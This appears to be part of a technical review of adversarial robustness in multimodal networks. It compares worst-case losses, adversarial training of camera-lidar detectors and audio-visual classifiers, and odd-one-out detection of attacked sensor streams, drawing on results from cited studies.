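Training for the worst damage is an older idea than MaxSSN. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis proposed training classifiers against the most harmful deletion of input features, a setting they called "nightmare at test time". *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) compares their method with training for the average random deletion on images of handwritten digits, and finds that average-case training did better throughout. But the test also deleted pixels at random, the condition that average-case training prepares for. A worst-case loss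 should help mainly when performance in the worst case matters most.

More recent methods mostly apply the maximum to missing streams or neglected branches instead of corrupted inputs. Wu, Shuai and Shen (2026), in *REMIND*, treat every combination of available streams as a group of patients, since few patients have every scan and test. They minimize the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(\theta).$$

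Here $R_k$ is the average loss of group $k$, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Training multiplies each weight by $\exp(\gamma R_k)$ and rescales, where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weights respond. This shifts weight gradually toward the groups with higher loss, whereas TrainSSN jumps to the single worst stream. If two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 1, their weights become 0.38 and 0.62.

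On a breast-density task with four mammogram views, this weighting raised the lowest accuracy among the reported combinations from 72.7% to 74.0%, a small gain. Overall accuracy, which is the wrong measure for a worst-group loss, rose only from 80.5% to 80.7%. The same weighting could apply to corruption if each group were a different damaged stream.

*Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) describes a related scheme in which a teacher model selects which streams to hide from a student model, instead of dropping streams at a fixed rate. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) covers another, RedCore, which adjusts how much supervision each stream receives when some are missing more often than others.

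Fernando, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization*, apply the maximum to clean branches. They add a small prediction head to each branch and minimize

$$f_{\text{fused}} + \lambda \max_k \big(f_k - f_k^*\big),$$

where $f_{\text{fused}}$ is the ordinary loss with all streams, $f_k$ is the loss of branch $k$ alone, and $f_k^*$ is the lowest loss that branch could reach. The subtraction matters because some streams carry less information than others. Without it, the maximum could stay fixed on a stream that training cannot improve any further. MaxSSN has no such correction, so in the linear example with squared weights of 1, 6 and 4, it keeps selecting stream 2 even at the optimum.

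On CREMA-D, a set of audio-visual recordings of acted emotions, their method raised accuracy with both streams from 60.26% to 75.96%, and accuracy with the video branch alone from 22.69% to 59.76%. Adding the branch losses with equal weights, without the maximum, improved the video branch about as much, to 59.66%, but accuracy with both streams reached only 65.50%. These tests used clean data, so they show better use of a neglected stream, which could serve as a backup, but they don't show tolerance of a corrupted one.

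Driving data give a reason to keep treating streams unequally. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar detector trained with modality dropout at a 15% rate. It beat a comparison detector by 8.4 points under camera noise and 4.5 under lidar noise, which suggests that lidar can make up for a degraded image more easily than a camera can make up for degraded lidar. A worst-stream loss would direct training towards the harder case, which uniform random removal does not do.

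Training on random corruption, without selecting the worst input, can also work well if the fusion step suits it. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation of white matter* (2026) tests three networks that outline damaged tissue in brain scans, all trained with randomly corrupted inputs. One network has a learned router that controls how much each scan contributes. It handled heavily corrupted scans almost as well as scans marked as missing. It outperformed both other networks on corrupted scans but was slightly less accurate when scans were marked as missing.

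### From random noise to attacks

All of these deep-network experiments use random corruption, missing streams or clean data. Kim and Ghosh's only treatment of attacks is a theoretical analysis in their appendix. It replaces the random noise in MaxSSN with the most harmful change $\eta_i$ in an allowed set $S_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdvMaxSSN}} = \max_i \; \max_{\eta_i \in S_i} L\big(y,\, f(x_i + \eta_i,\; x_{-i})\big).$$

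They apply this loss to a linear classifier with the same private and shared components. If an attacker can change each value in stream 1 by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst attack shifts the classifier's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights on that stream, so absolute weights replace squared ones. In the running example, the absolute weights are 1 and 1.41 for the private components and 2 for the shared one. The best split of the shared weight is about 1.21 and 0.79, and the worst attack on either stream then shifts the score by about $2.21\varepsilon$.

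Kim and Ghosh conclude that when the private weights differ by no more than the shared weight, ordinary adversarial training on all streams at once can protect equally well against single-source attacks. But their derivation shows only that this training allows the best split of the shared weight. An attack on both streams shifts the score by $4.41\varepsilon$ whether the split is 1.21 and 0.79 or 0 and 2, so training against it favors neither. With a split of 0 and 2, an attack on stream 2 alone shifts the score by $3.41\varepsilon$.

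Results from a linear classifier do not establish how a deep detector trained with TrainSSN would respond to an attack. Training on large random noise teaches the network to cope with obvious damage, while PGD searches for the small change the network handles worst. Yang and colleagues therefore classify TrainSSN as a defence against corruptions and treat worst-case attacks on one stream as a separate problem. Running PGD inside TrainSSN would address this difference directly, but with three streams and ten attack steps, it would add 30 forward and backward passes to every corrupted update.

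## The case for adversarial training of the branches

Some researchers harden each branch by training it on the attacks it may face. They argue that a multimodal network is no safer than its weakest branch. If an attacker can distort one branch's features enough, the fusion step passes the error on, however accurate the other branches are.

Suppose a detector adds a camera score and a lidar score, and reports a car when the sum is above zero. Both scores are 2 for a real car. An attack that lowers the camera score to −5 brings the sum to −3, so the detector misses the car even though the lidar score is unchanged. If adversarial training limits the drop from the same attack to 3, the sum is at least 1 and the detector still reports the car. In the bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues, this training reduces $\tau$, the sensitivity that modality dropout does not address.

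Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, found a weak branch of this kind in MMF, a detector that projects camera features into 3D and joins them to lidar features. They placed a virtual object with adjustable shape and colours on the roofs of cars in recorded street scenes and rendered it into both sensors' data. An attack succeeded if it hid the car or made the detector report one that did not exist. The object succeeded in 15.33% of cases when optimized against the lidar branch alone, 49.59% against the camera branch alone, and 49.76% against both. The best object against a detector with only lidar succeeded in 32.60%. Adding a camera therefore made the lidar harder to exploit, but the camera was easier to exploit than lidar alone had been.

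The weakest-branch argument assumes the fusion step relies on every branch. A network that could discard a manipulated branch might be safer than its weakest branch. Hardening the branches has the advantage of not requiring the attacked branch to be identified.

### Training objectives and their cost

The simplest objective attacks one chosen stream $i$ throughout training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big)\Big].$$

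Alternating training attacks a different stream at each update. Over many updates it minimizes the average of the single-stream losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_i} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i,\; x_{-i}),\; y\big)\Big].$$

Joint training attacks all streams at once, each within its own budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_1\| \le \epsilon_1, \dots, \|\delta_n\| \le \epsilon_n} L\big(f(x_1 + \delta_1, \dots, x_n + \delta_n),\; y\big)\Big].$$

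The table compares how much computation they need with how much is needed to train on the worst single stream, the adversarial version of Kim and Ghosh's loss. One pass means a forward and a backward pass through the network.

| Streams attacked | Passes per update, $n$ streams and $K$ steps | 3 streams, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed stream | $K + 1$ | 11 |
| Alternating streams | $K + 1$ | 11 |
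| Worst single stream | $nK + 1$ | 31 |
| All streams jointly | $K + 1$ | 11 |

A joint attack takes about as many passes as an attack on one stream, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every stream. Finding the stream where an attack raises the loss most requires attacking each one separately, plus a few forward passes to compare the losses.

Adversarial training takes more computation on long recordings. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation by dividing each clip into segments, computing one perturbation per segment from a sample of its frames, and applying it to the whole segment. Sampling more frames improved robustness, but with diminishing returns.

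The joint loss is at least as large as any single-stream loss, because the attacker can leave the other streams unchanged. A network that performs well under joint attacks must therefore perform well under single-stream attacks with the same budgets. But joint training never gives the network a clean stream, so it does not directly teach the network to compensate for one bad input with the good ones. It may also reduce clean accuracy in order to resist simultaneous attacks on several streams, even if the designer does not expect such attacks.

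Researchers who train image classifiers against several types of attack face a similar choice. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) explains that minimizing the average loss suits defense against an attacker who picks a type at random, while minimizing the maximum loss suits defense against one who picks the most damaging type. The choice may matter less in practice. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), the two objectives reached very similar losses because most images were safe from either every type of attack or none. That result concerns different attacks on one image, so it may not carry over to attacks on separate streams.

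### Adversarial training of camera-lidar detectors

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared single-stream and joint training on driving data in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, with mostly discouraging results. They built two camera-lidar versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws two-dimensional boxes on an image. The lidar input was a depth map with the gaps between laser points filled in, plus a map of each filled-in pixel's distance from a real measurement. The early-fusion detector stacked these maps with the colour channels. The detector they called late fusion joined features from two separate branches before a shared output stage, so it is closer to middle fusion.

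The detectors were trained from scratch on Waymo, a public collection of driving recordings, because weights pretrained on photographs might have favoured the camera. On clean data, mean average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for late fusion, 0.322 for a camera-only detector and 0.238 for a lidar-only one.

The PGD attacks changed each pixel by a limited number of intensity levels or moved each lidar point by a limited distance. Some covered the entire input, while others changed only the area inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do with stickers or paint. Before adversarial training, the fusion detectors resisted attacks on one sensor better than a detector that used only that sensor. Early fusion was clearly more robust than late fusion under full-image attacks, but the difference was small under the other attacks.

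Wang and colleagues adversarially trained the detectors using one-step attacks with a random start, which could change each pixel by up to 2 intensity levels and move each lidar point by up to 0.3 metres. Training on full-image attacks cut the early-fusion detector's precision on clean inputs from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made that detector less robust to image attacks, except those so strong that every detector did badly. The late-fusion detector became more robust, but only to full-image attacks. The same training made the camera-only detector more robust to moderate image attacks, so the failure seems specific to fusion.

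Training on lidar attacks reduced clean precision less. Early fusion's clean precision fell to 0.301 after training on full-lidar attacks and to 0.338 after training on attacks inside car boxes. Both kinds of training helped early fusion resist full-lidar attacks, but the original detector was more robust to lidar attacks confined to car boxes than any of the adversarially trained ones.

Training on attacks against one stream usually made detectors less robust to attacks on the other. Detectors trained on full-image attacks became much more vulnerable to lidar attacks, and most trained on lidar attacks became somewhat more vulnerable to image attacks. The exception was the late-fusion detector trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes, which was about as robust to image attacks as before.

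Joint training reduced these problems but brought only small gains. Early fusion became more robust than the original detector to attacks on the full image or the full lidar input. Late fusion remained less robust than the original detector to image attacks, and both fusion models were less robust than it to lidar attacks inside car boxes. Joint training worked best with attacks confined to car boxes. This nearly always outperformed training on full-input attacks, even when the test attack covered the full input.

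Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on KITTI and added AVOD, the detector that Kim and Ghosh used. The table gives precision on clean data. The AVOD scores are for cars only, so they are not comparable with the others.

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Full image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, car boxes only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
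| Full lidar | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar, car boxes only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both streams, full | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both streams, car boxes only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Training on attacks confined to car boxes reduced clean precision less in every comparison. Full-image training reduced clean precision less than it had on Waymo, with early fusion losing 14% of its clean precision instead of 45%. With full-lidar training, early fusion lost about 17% on both datasets.

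The AVOD results are more favourable to joint training. Training on either stream alone made that stream slightly more robust and the other less robust. Joint training made AVOD far more robust to image attacks than lidar training did, with little change in its robustness to lidar attacks. The test sets were small (202 frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI), so minor differences between detectors may be due to chance, but the fall from 0.361 to 0.200 is too large to dismiss as chance.

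### Why hardening one stream can harm another

Some of the harm reflects lower precision overall. A detector that scores 0.200 on clean data is already 0.161 below the original before any attack on the lidar.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower precision to overfitting to the attack. They give the example of a late-fusion detector that, after training on full-image attacks, drew a box that contained the car but was far too large to locate it precisely. Their comparison of full-input and car-box attacks supports this explanation, because training on attacks confined to the car's box did less damage to clean precision and to the other stream. The comparison does not show whether anything besides the general loss of precision made the other stream more vulnerable.

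Adversarial training on one stream may make the network rely more on the stream that stays clean. In the bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues, the largest attack a network is guaranteed to resist equals its total margin divided by its sensitivity to the attacked stream. Suppose the margin is 6 and the sensitivities are 3 for the camera and 1 for the lidar. The network is then guaranteed to resist camera attacks up to size 2 and lidar attacks up to size 6. If adversarial training on the camera cuts the camera sensitivity to 1 but raises the lidar sensitivity to 2 and reduces the margin to 5, the guaranteed limit rises to 5 for camera attacks but falls to 2.5 for lidar attacks.

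This shift would fit the AVOD results, in which one stream became more robust and the other less. It can't fully explain the early-fusion results on Waymo, where image training also weakened resistance to image attacks. Wang and colleagues did not measure these sensitivities, so the explanation remains conjecture.

Interference between the streams in shared layers is unlikely to be the main cause. Early fusion processes both streams with the same filters, yet after image training it generally resisted lidar attacks better than late fusion, which has separate branches.

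The training attack may also have been too weak. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which leaves a network vulnerable to PGD. Consistent with this, image training clearly improved early fusion's resistance to attacks transferred from the camera-only detector, but not to white-box PGD. This is only suggestive, because transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The random starting point should also have reduced the risk of overfitting, and a longer training schedule did not improve robustness. Training with multi-step attacks would be a better test.

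### Gains against a physical object

Tu and colleagues used adversarial training against their rooftop object and had much more success. Rendering the object into both sensors' data is slow, so instead of optimizing a new object for every training example, they kept a single one and updated it five times for each update of the detector. Attack success fell from 49.76% to 14.97%, while average precision on clean data dropped by only about half a point, from 84.64.

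They then added denoising layers to the camera branch, which lowered attack success to 10.82% and clean precision to 83.97. Randomly shaped and coloured objects had a similar success rate, 9.17%, against the original detector, so optimizing the object no longer gave the attack much advantage.

With the denoising layers, the rate at which attacks hid a car fell from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the rate at which they created a false car fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu and colleagues trace many of the false cars to the fusion step, which can match a camera pixel showing the object to a lidar point far behind it. Hardening the branches does not correct that mismatch.

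Their attack was also more limited than a full-image attack. A single object, at most 1.6 metres wide and 1 metre tall, had to work on every car in every scene, whereas PGD can change each pixel of each image separately. They warn that training against one kind of attack may not protect against others.

### Gains with sound, video and text

In audio-visual classification, joint adversarial training improved resistance to attacks on either stream with little or no loss of clean accuracy. In the Kinetics-Sounds experiments by Yang, Wei and colleagues, it added 26 points of accuracy under an audio attack and raised accuracy under a video attack from 61.6% to 63.2%. Under a PGD attack on both streams, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 50.7%. On UCF101, where the two streams are colour video and a record of motion between frames, accuracy under a joint attack rose from 43.1% to 59.8%, while clean accuracy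 fell by 1.4 points.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested defences on Kinetics-Sounds against a stronger joint attack, which also pushes the audio and video features apart. Methods with adversarial training outperformed the others by 10.9 points. Their own version of adversarial training, which varies the difficulty of the attacks in cycles, was 2.28 points better than the next best.

VARMAT, the method from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, adds a penalty to joint training that falls most heavily on vulnerable streams. It applies attacks to each stream's features, since text and tables have no natural equivalent of a small pixel change. The budget for stream $m$ is $\lambda\|x_m\|$, a fixed fraction of the size of its features. To first order, the most harmful change points along the gradient and raises the loss by

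$$\Delta L_m \approx \lambda\,\|x_m\|\,\|\nabla_{x_m} L\|.$$

The product of feature size and gradient size therefore estimates the stream's vulnerability, and computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass. During training, VARMAT adds the penalty $\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$ to the loss on attacked inputs, where $\beta$ sets its strength. Every stream contributes to the penalty in proportion to the size of its gradient. Penalizing only the most vulnerable stream gave worse results.

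The penalty leaves out feature size because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the features, which would also shrink the attacker's budget. In a variant that included feature size, accuracy rose from 65.58% to 72.80% under attacks on features but fell from 53.67% to 2.76% under attacks on the raw inputs.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment task with video, text and audio. Both adversarial methods used one-step attacks at $\lambda = 0.01$ in training, while the test used ten-step PGD at much larger budgets.

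| Training method | Clean | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.92 | 22.87 | 0.00 |
| Joint adversarial | 78.83 | 71.53 | 55.76 |
| Joint adversarial with VARMAT | 79.15 | 75.17 | 68.49 |

Most of the improvement came from joint adversarial training itself. VARMAT added less than 4 points at the smaller budget and 12.73 at the larger one.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy under attack rose by up to 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points on three datasets, the largest gain on each across four training methods and several attacks. The 22.21-point gain was on UR-FUNNY, a humour-detection task, where accuracy rose from 35.82% to 58.03% with no loss on clean data. The 11.19-point gain was on AV-MNIST, which pairs images of digits with sound. Accuracy there rose from 1.55% to only 12.74%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, and clean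 accuracy fell by 5.56 points.

Robustness to attacks on features did not always carry over to raw inputs. The version that gained 12.73 points on CMU-MOSEI scored 9.58% when PGD attacked the inputs at $\lambda = 0.1$, while the other three versions scored between 39% and 54%. This test was harsh because it allowed input values outside their natural range. VARMAT also needs testing with attacks that do not use gradients, because it penalizes gradients, and a small gradient can make PGD less effective without making the network more robust.

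### Robust-MAIL on medical images

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) presents Robust-MAIL, a network that uses both adversarial training and randomness. It replaces some learned filters with random ones and adds noise to the weights that control how it combines features. It redraws the random filters and noise at test time, so an attack computed for one draw may fail on the next.

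Under PGD on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, the undefended network scored 0%, the best competing defence 60.8% and Robust-MAIL 65.6%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, Robust-MAIL raised accuracy under attack from 2.58% to 90.5%. On mammograms with only two classes, normal and cancer, it reached just 54.3%. The results tables omit Robust-MAIL's accuracy on clean data, so it is unclear how much the defence lowers it.

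The attacks may have been too weak to support these figures. The budget was 4/255 per pixel, but the step size was 10/255, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its allowed range and PGD could not make fine adjustments. An adaptive attacker could also average gradients over many random draws to find a change that works on most of them. Dhar and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but they computed the perturbations on a different network and transferred them, which probably explains why Robust-MAIL scored higher under AutoAttack (78.6% on skin lesions) than under PGD.

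Each dataset in the robustness tests contained one kind of image, so the experiments provide evidence about hardening an image classifier, but not about whether a clean stream can compensate for an attacked one.

### What separates failure from success

The choice of streams to attack during training explains part of the difference. All the clear gains came from attacking every stream at once or using an attack object visible to both sensors, while the worst failures came from attacking only one stream. In an experiment with VARMAT, attacking only video, the most vulnerable stream on CMU-MOSEI, also gave lower robustness than attacking all streams in three of the four training methods. But joint training cannot be the whole explanation, because it helped the YOLOv4 detectors only slightly.

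The area and type of attack also matter. The evidence is best for this factor, since Wang and colleagues compared full-input and car-box attacks on the same detectors with the same budgets. Tu and colleagues' success fits the pattern, because their object covered only a small part of the scene.

Attack budgets are harder to compare. Yang, Wei and colleagues limited the total ($\ell_2$) size of a single-stream attack to 1.0. Wang and colleagues allowed every value in a 640 by 640 colour image to change by 2 levels, which gives a total of about 8.7 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their detectors therefore probably faced a harder attack, although the networks may scale their inputs differently. VARMAT used a very small budget in training and kept its clean accuracy in most tests.

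Detectors may also be harder to make robust than classifiers, since a detector must find every object and place each box precisely. But Tu and colleagues made a detector robust with little loss of performance, so the task alone does not explain the failures. No study has varied the attacked streams, the attack budget and the task one at a time.

How the network weights its streams affects the size of the gain. When Yang, Wei and colleagues combined adversarial training with CRMT, their method for strengthening the weaker branch and adjusting the weights, accuracy under an audio attack rose from 36.9% to 46.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.2%. The same network scored 62.6% with no audio at all, so even after this training it would have done 16 points better by ignoring the attacked stream.

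## The case for detecting and excluding the inconsistent input

If a network could recognise an attacked stream, it could exclude that stream and answer from the rest. Yang, Lin and colleagues, who built the car detector in the running example, first presented a way to do this at a conference in 2021. They train the fusion step to compare the streams. If the camera features indicate an empty road while both depth maps indicate a car, the camera image is probably the false one. The method relies on the attacker being unable to change the other inputs, and it leaves the branches as fragile as before.

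### How ordinary fusion fails

Yang and colleagues tested ordinary networks on three tasks with three streams each. The first was detection on KITTI. The second was recognising actions in EPIC-Kitchens from video frames, sound and optical flow, which records the motion between frames. Each action pairs one of 126 verbs with one of 331 nouns. The third, on CMU-MOSI, was judging from video, sound and text whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative.

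Networks that concatenate the features of the three branches failed when ten-step PGD attacked any single stream. Action accuracy fell from 30.2% to 0.0% whichever stream the attack changed. Precision for medium-difficulty cars fell from 93.5 to 14.3 with the camera image attacked, 1.6 with the lidar depth map and 3.6 with the stereo depth map. On the sentiment task, replacing one word per sentence cut accuracy from 79.8% to 39.5%, which is worse than guessing.

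Averaging the outputs of three separately trained networks did not help. Action accuracy again fell to zero, and car precision fell to between 3.1 and 12.6. As with the three distance estimates, one false input can move an average by any amount.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the network combines its streams. In one test, researchers trained a classifier on a single branch, computed the attack against it, and fed the altered input to the full network alongside two clean streams. Action accuracy fell to 0.5% or less whether the network combined its streams by concatenation or averaging.

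Averaging worked much better in a test on UCF101 where the streams were frames of the same video. When one frame was attacked, accuracy was 46.9% with two frames and 67.0% with five, compared with 73.5% for five clean frames. A network that stacked the frames at its input scored only 22.5% when one of five frames was attacked. Yang and colleagues suggest that early fusion lets the attacked input distort the features of the clean ones, and they designed their defence for middle and late fusion.

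### Odd-one-out learning and leave-one-out fusion

The defence takes a network trained on clean data, freezes the weights of its branches, and adds two parts between the branches and the output layers.

One is the odd-one-out network $o$. It takes the features $z_1, \dots, z_k$ from all $k$ branches and outputs $k + 1$ probabilities. For the car detector these are the probabilities that the camera image is the odd one out, that the lidar map is, that the stereo map is, and that none is. The idea comes from a 2017 method by Basura Fernando and others for learning from unlabelled video. Training minimizes

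$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{odd}} = -\log o(z)_{k+1} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log o(z_i^*,\, z_{-i})_i,$$

where $z_i^*$ is the feature vector that branch $i$ computes from an attacked input. The first term is large if the network assigns a low probability to "none" on clean data. Each of the other terms is large if the network assigns a low probability to the stream that the attack changed. Nobody has to label these examples by hand, because the training program knows which stream it attacked.

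The other new part is a set of $k + 1$ small fusion networks. Network $e_i$ receives the features of every stream except $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ receives them all. The probabilities serve as weights for their outputs:

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z).$$

The output layers turn $z_{\text{out}}$ into a prediction. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, adds up the ordinary prediction error on the clean example and on each of the $k$ versions with one attacked stream. One training update has four steps:

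1. Run a clean example through the network and record both losses.
2. For each stream in turn, run PGD against the whole current network, including the new parts, to raise the prediction error.
3. Combine the features of each attacked stream with the clean features of the others, and add the resulting losses to the total.
4. Update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers to reduce the total, leaving the branches unchanged.

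This is adversarial training of the fusion step alone. Yang and colleagues say it takes less computation than training the whole network, because it updates only 3.3% of the parameters on KITTI. That share is about 5% on the sentiment task but 65% on EPIC-Kitchens. Freezing the branches also does not reduce the computation needed for the attacks, since PGD still has to trace gradients through them to reach the input. Because each stream needs its own attack, an update takes about as many passes as training on the worst single stream.

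In the car detector, both new parts work separately at each position of the feature map, so the detector can exclude the camera in one part of the scene and use it elsewhere. This should help against an attack that covers only a small area.

### One forward pass

Suppose an attack on the camera hides a car. To keep the arithmetic simple, each fusion network in this example outputs one score instead of a set of features, and the detector reports a car if the weighted sum of these scores is above zero. The numbers are invented.

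| Fusion network | Streams it receives | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Lidar, stereo | 2 | 0.90 |
| $e_2$ | Camera, stereo | −6 | 0.03 |
| $e_3$ | Camera, lidar | −5 | 0.02 |
| $e_4$ | All three | −4 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum is $1.80 - 0.18 - 0.10 - 0.20 = 1.32$, so the detector reports the car. Only $e_1$ does not depend on the camera, and it contributes most to the sum because the odd-one-out network assigned the camera a 90% probability of being the odd stream.

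If the attack also shifts the weights to 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, the sum becomes −0.55 and the detector misses the car. The odd-one-out network still identifies the right stream, since 0.60 is the highest of the four probabilities. With the original weights, an attack that drives the score of $e_2$ down to −60 would also succeed, with a sum of −0.30. A small weight reduces the attacked stream's influence but does not remove it, so a correct detection does not guarantee a correct prediction. Using only the fusion network with the highest weight would give a score of 2 in all three cases, but a wrong choice would do more damage.

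### Results on three tasks

Yang and colleagues compared their method with two earlier defences, the latent ensemble layer from Kim and Ghosh and a gate that multiplies each stream's features by a learned weight. They retrained both on single-source attacks. The table gives average precision for cars of medium difficulty and percentage accuracy for the other tasks. The oracle is a network trained without the attacked stream.

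| Task | Attacked stream | Concatenation | Gate | Odd-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | None | 93.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 | – |
| Cars | Camera | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars | Lidar depth | 1.6 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Actions | None | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | – |
| Actions | Video frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Actions | Motion | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
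| Actions | Sound | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Sentiment | None | 79.8 | 78.8 | 82.0 | – |
| Sentiment | Sound | 56.9 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Sentiment | Video | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Sentiment | Text | 39.5 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

The odd-one-out detector's most impressive results are on cars, where it came within 5.4 points of the oracle and beat the gate by at least 27.9 points under every attack. The latent ensemble layer did badly on cars, with precision of 71.4 on clean data and below 10 under every attack.

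The defense did little harm to performance on clean data. Car precision fell by 2.9 points, but when the experimenters repeated the comparison on three splits of the validation data, the ordinary detector averaged 92.8 and the defended one 91.3, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.7. Clean accuracy rose slightly on the other two tasks.

The gains over the gate were smaller on sentiment, at 3.9 to 6.7 points. With seven grades of sentiment instead of two, the method trailed the oracle by 7 to 10 points.

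### Does the network detect the attacked stream?

The odd-one-out network's detection rates are consistent with the intended explanation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it correctly identified the attacked stream or the absence of one. Guessing would score 25%.

| Task | Clean | Attacks on each of the three streams |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 96.2 | Camera 93.5, lidar 98.2, stereo 98.0 |
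| CMU-MOSI | 94.8 | Sound 95.3, video 91.2, text 86.4 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8 | Frames 73.4, motion 88.6, sound 84.7 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rates on EPIC-Kitchens to its streams sharing less information. When a clip's motion and sound have little in common, it is hard to detect that the picture is inconsistent with them. One in three clean clips triggered a false alarm, but this did not reduce accuracy on clean clips.

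Comparing the branches' predictions, such as box positions or class scores, instead of their features made detection worse on all three tasks. Under a camera attack, car precision fell from 85.1 to 77.6. The features presumably contain context that helps spot an attack and that the final predictions leave out.

A further test replaced the trained odd-one-out network with a random one. On EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy fell to zero whichever stream was attacked. On KITTI, car precision fell to 17.9 or less. Correct detection therefore accounts for most of the gain on those tasks. But on the sentiment task, the random network scored 74.5% under an audio attack, compared with 73.2% for the trained one. Under a text attack it scored 63.0%, 3 points below the trained one. Much of the improvement on that task must come from adversarial training of the fusion layers.

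The odd-one-out network may instead recognise traces that PGD leaves in a branch's features, without comparing streams. It trains on labelled PGD examples, so it could learn either skill. The lower detection rates on EPIC-Kitchens, where the streams share less information, suggest that it does make some comparison. Two experiments that Yang and colleagues do not report would help to settle the question. One would train a separate detector on each stream and compare the detection rates with those of the odd-one-out network. The other would swap in a clean image from a different scene, which contradicts the depth maps but contains no traces of an attack.

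### How strong were the attacks?

The white-box attacks had full access to the defended network, including the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers. PGD followed gradients through all of it, so an attack could benefit from changing the weights as well as the features. The experimenters call these attacks adaptive.

Under other attacks on EPIC-Kitchens, action accuracy was between 20.8% and 23.5% when PGD changed one branch's features directly, and between 17.5% and 27.7% when the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Attacks transferred from a single-stream classifier left accuracy between 24.5% and 27.1%. The ordinary white-box attack did more damage than these transferred attacks, as expected if its gradients are useful. The latent ensemble layer and the gate also kept accuracy above 21% under transferred attacks, so only attacks aimed at the whole network showed a clear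 difference between the methods.

But the main attack took only ten steps, and Yang and colleagues report no random restarts and no test of whether more steps would do more harm. Current practice is stricter. *FusionAudit* (2026), an audit of 18 models that process images and text, uses 40 steps and checks its results with 10 to 50 steps and three random seeds. Errors in attack code can also inflate results. *CosPGD* (2023) re-tested a published defence for image segmentation and found that mistakes in the original white-box attack had made the reported robustness figures incorrect.

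For comparison, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained the whole network, including its branches, on the sentiment task. This network scored 61.2% on clean data but 74.4% under a sound attack, 70.3% under a video attack and 69.9% under a text attack. Accuracy under the worst attack cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged, so these scores suggest a weak attack or a mistake in the evaluation. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about whether hardening the branches or excluding the inconsistent stream works better.

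The most important omission is an attack aimed jointly at the prediction and at the odd-one-out network. For stream $i$, such an attack could maximize

$$L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big) + \lambda \log o\big(g_i(x_i + \delta),\, z_{-i}\big)_{k+1}$$

within the same budget, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. The second term rewards changes that keep the probability of "none" high.

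The first term is enough in principle, because $f$ already includes the odd-one-out network. But PGD may get stuck, because the change that raises the prediction error fastest may also be the easiest to detect. Once the odd-one-out network gives the camera a probability near 1 of being the inconsistent input, small changes to the camera image hardly affect the prediction, so the gradient gives little information about how to improve the attack. The extra term would steer PGD away from such easily detected images.

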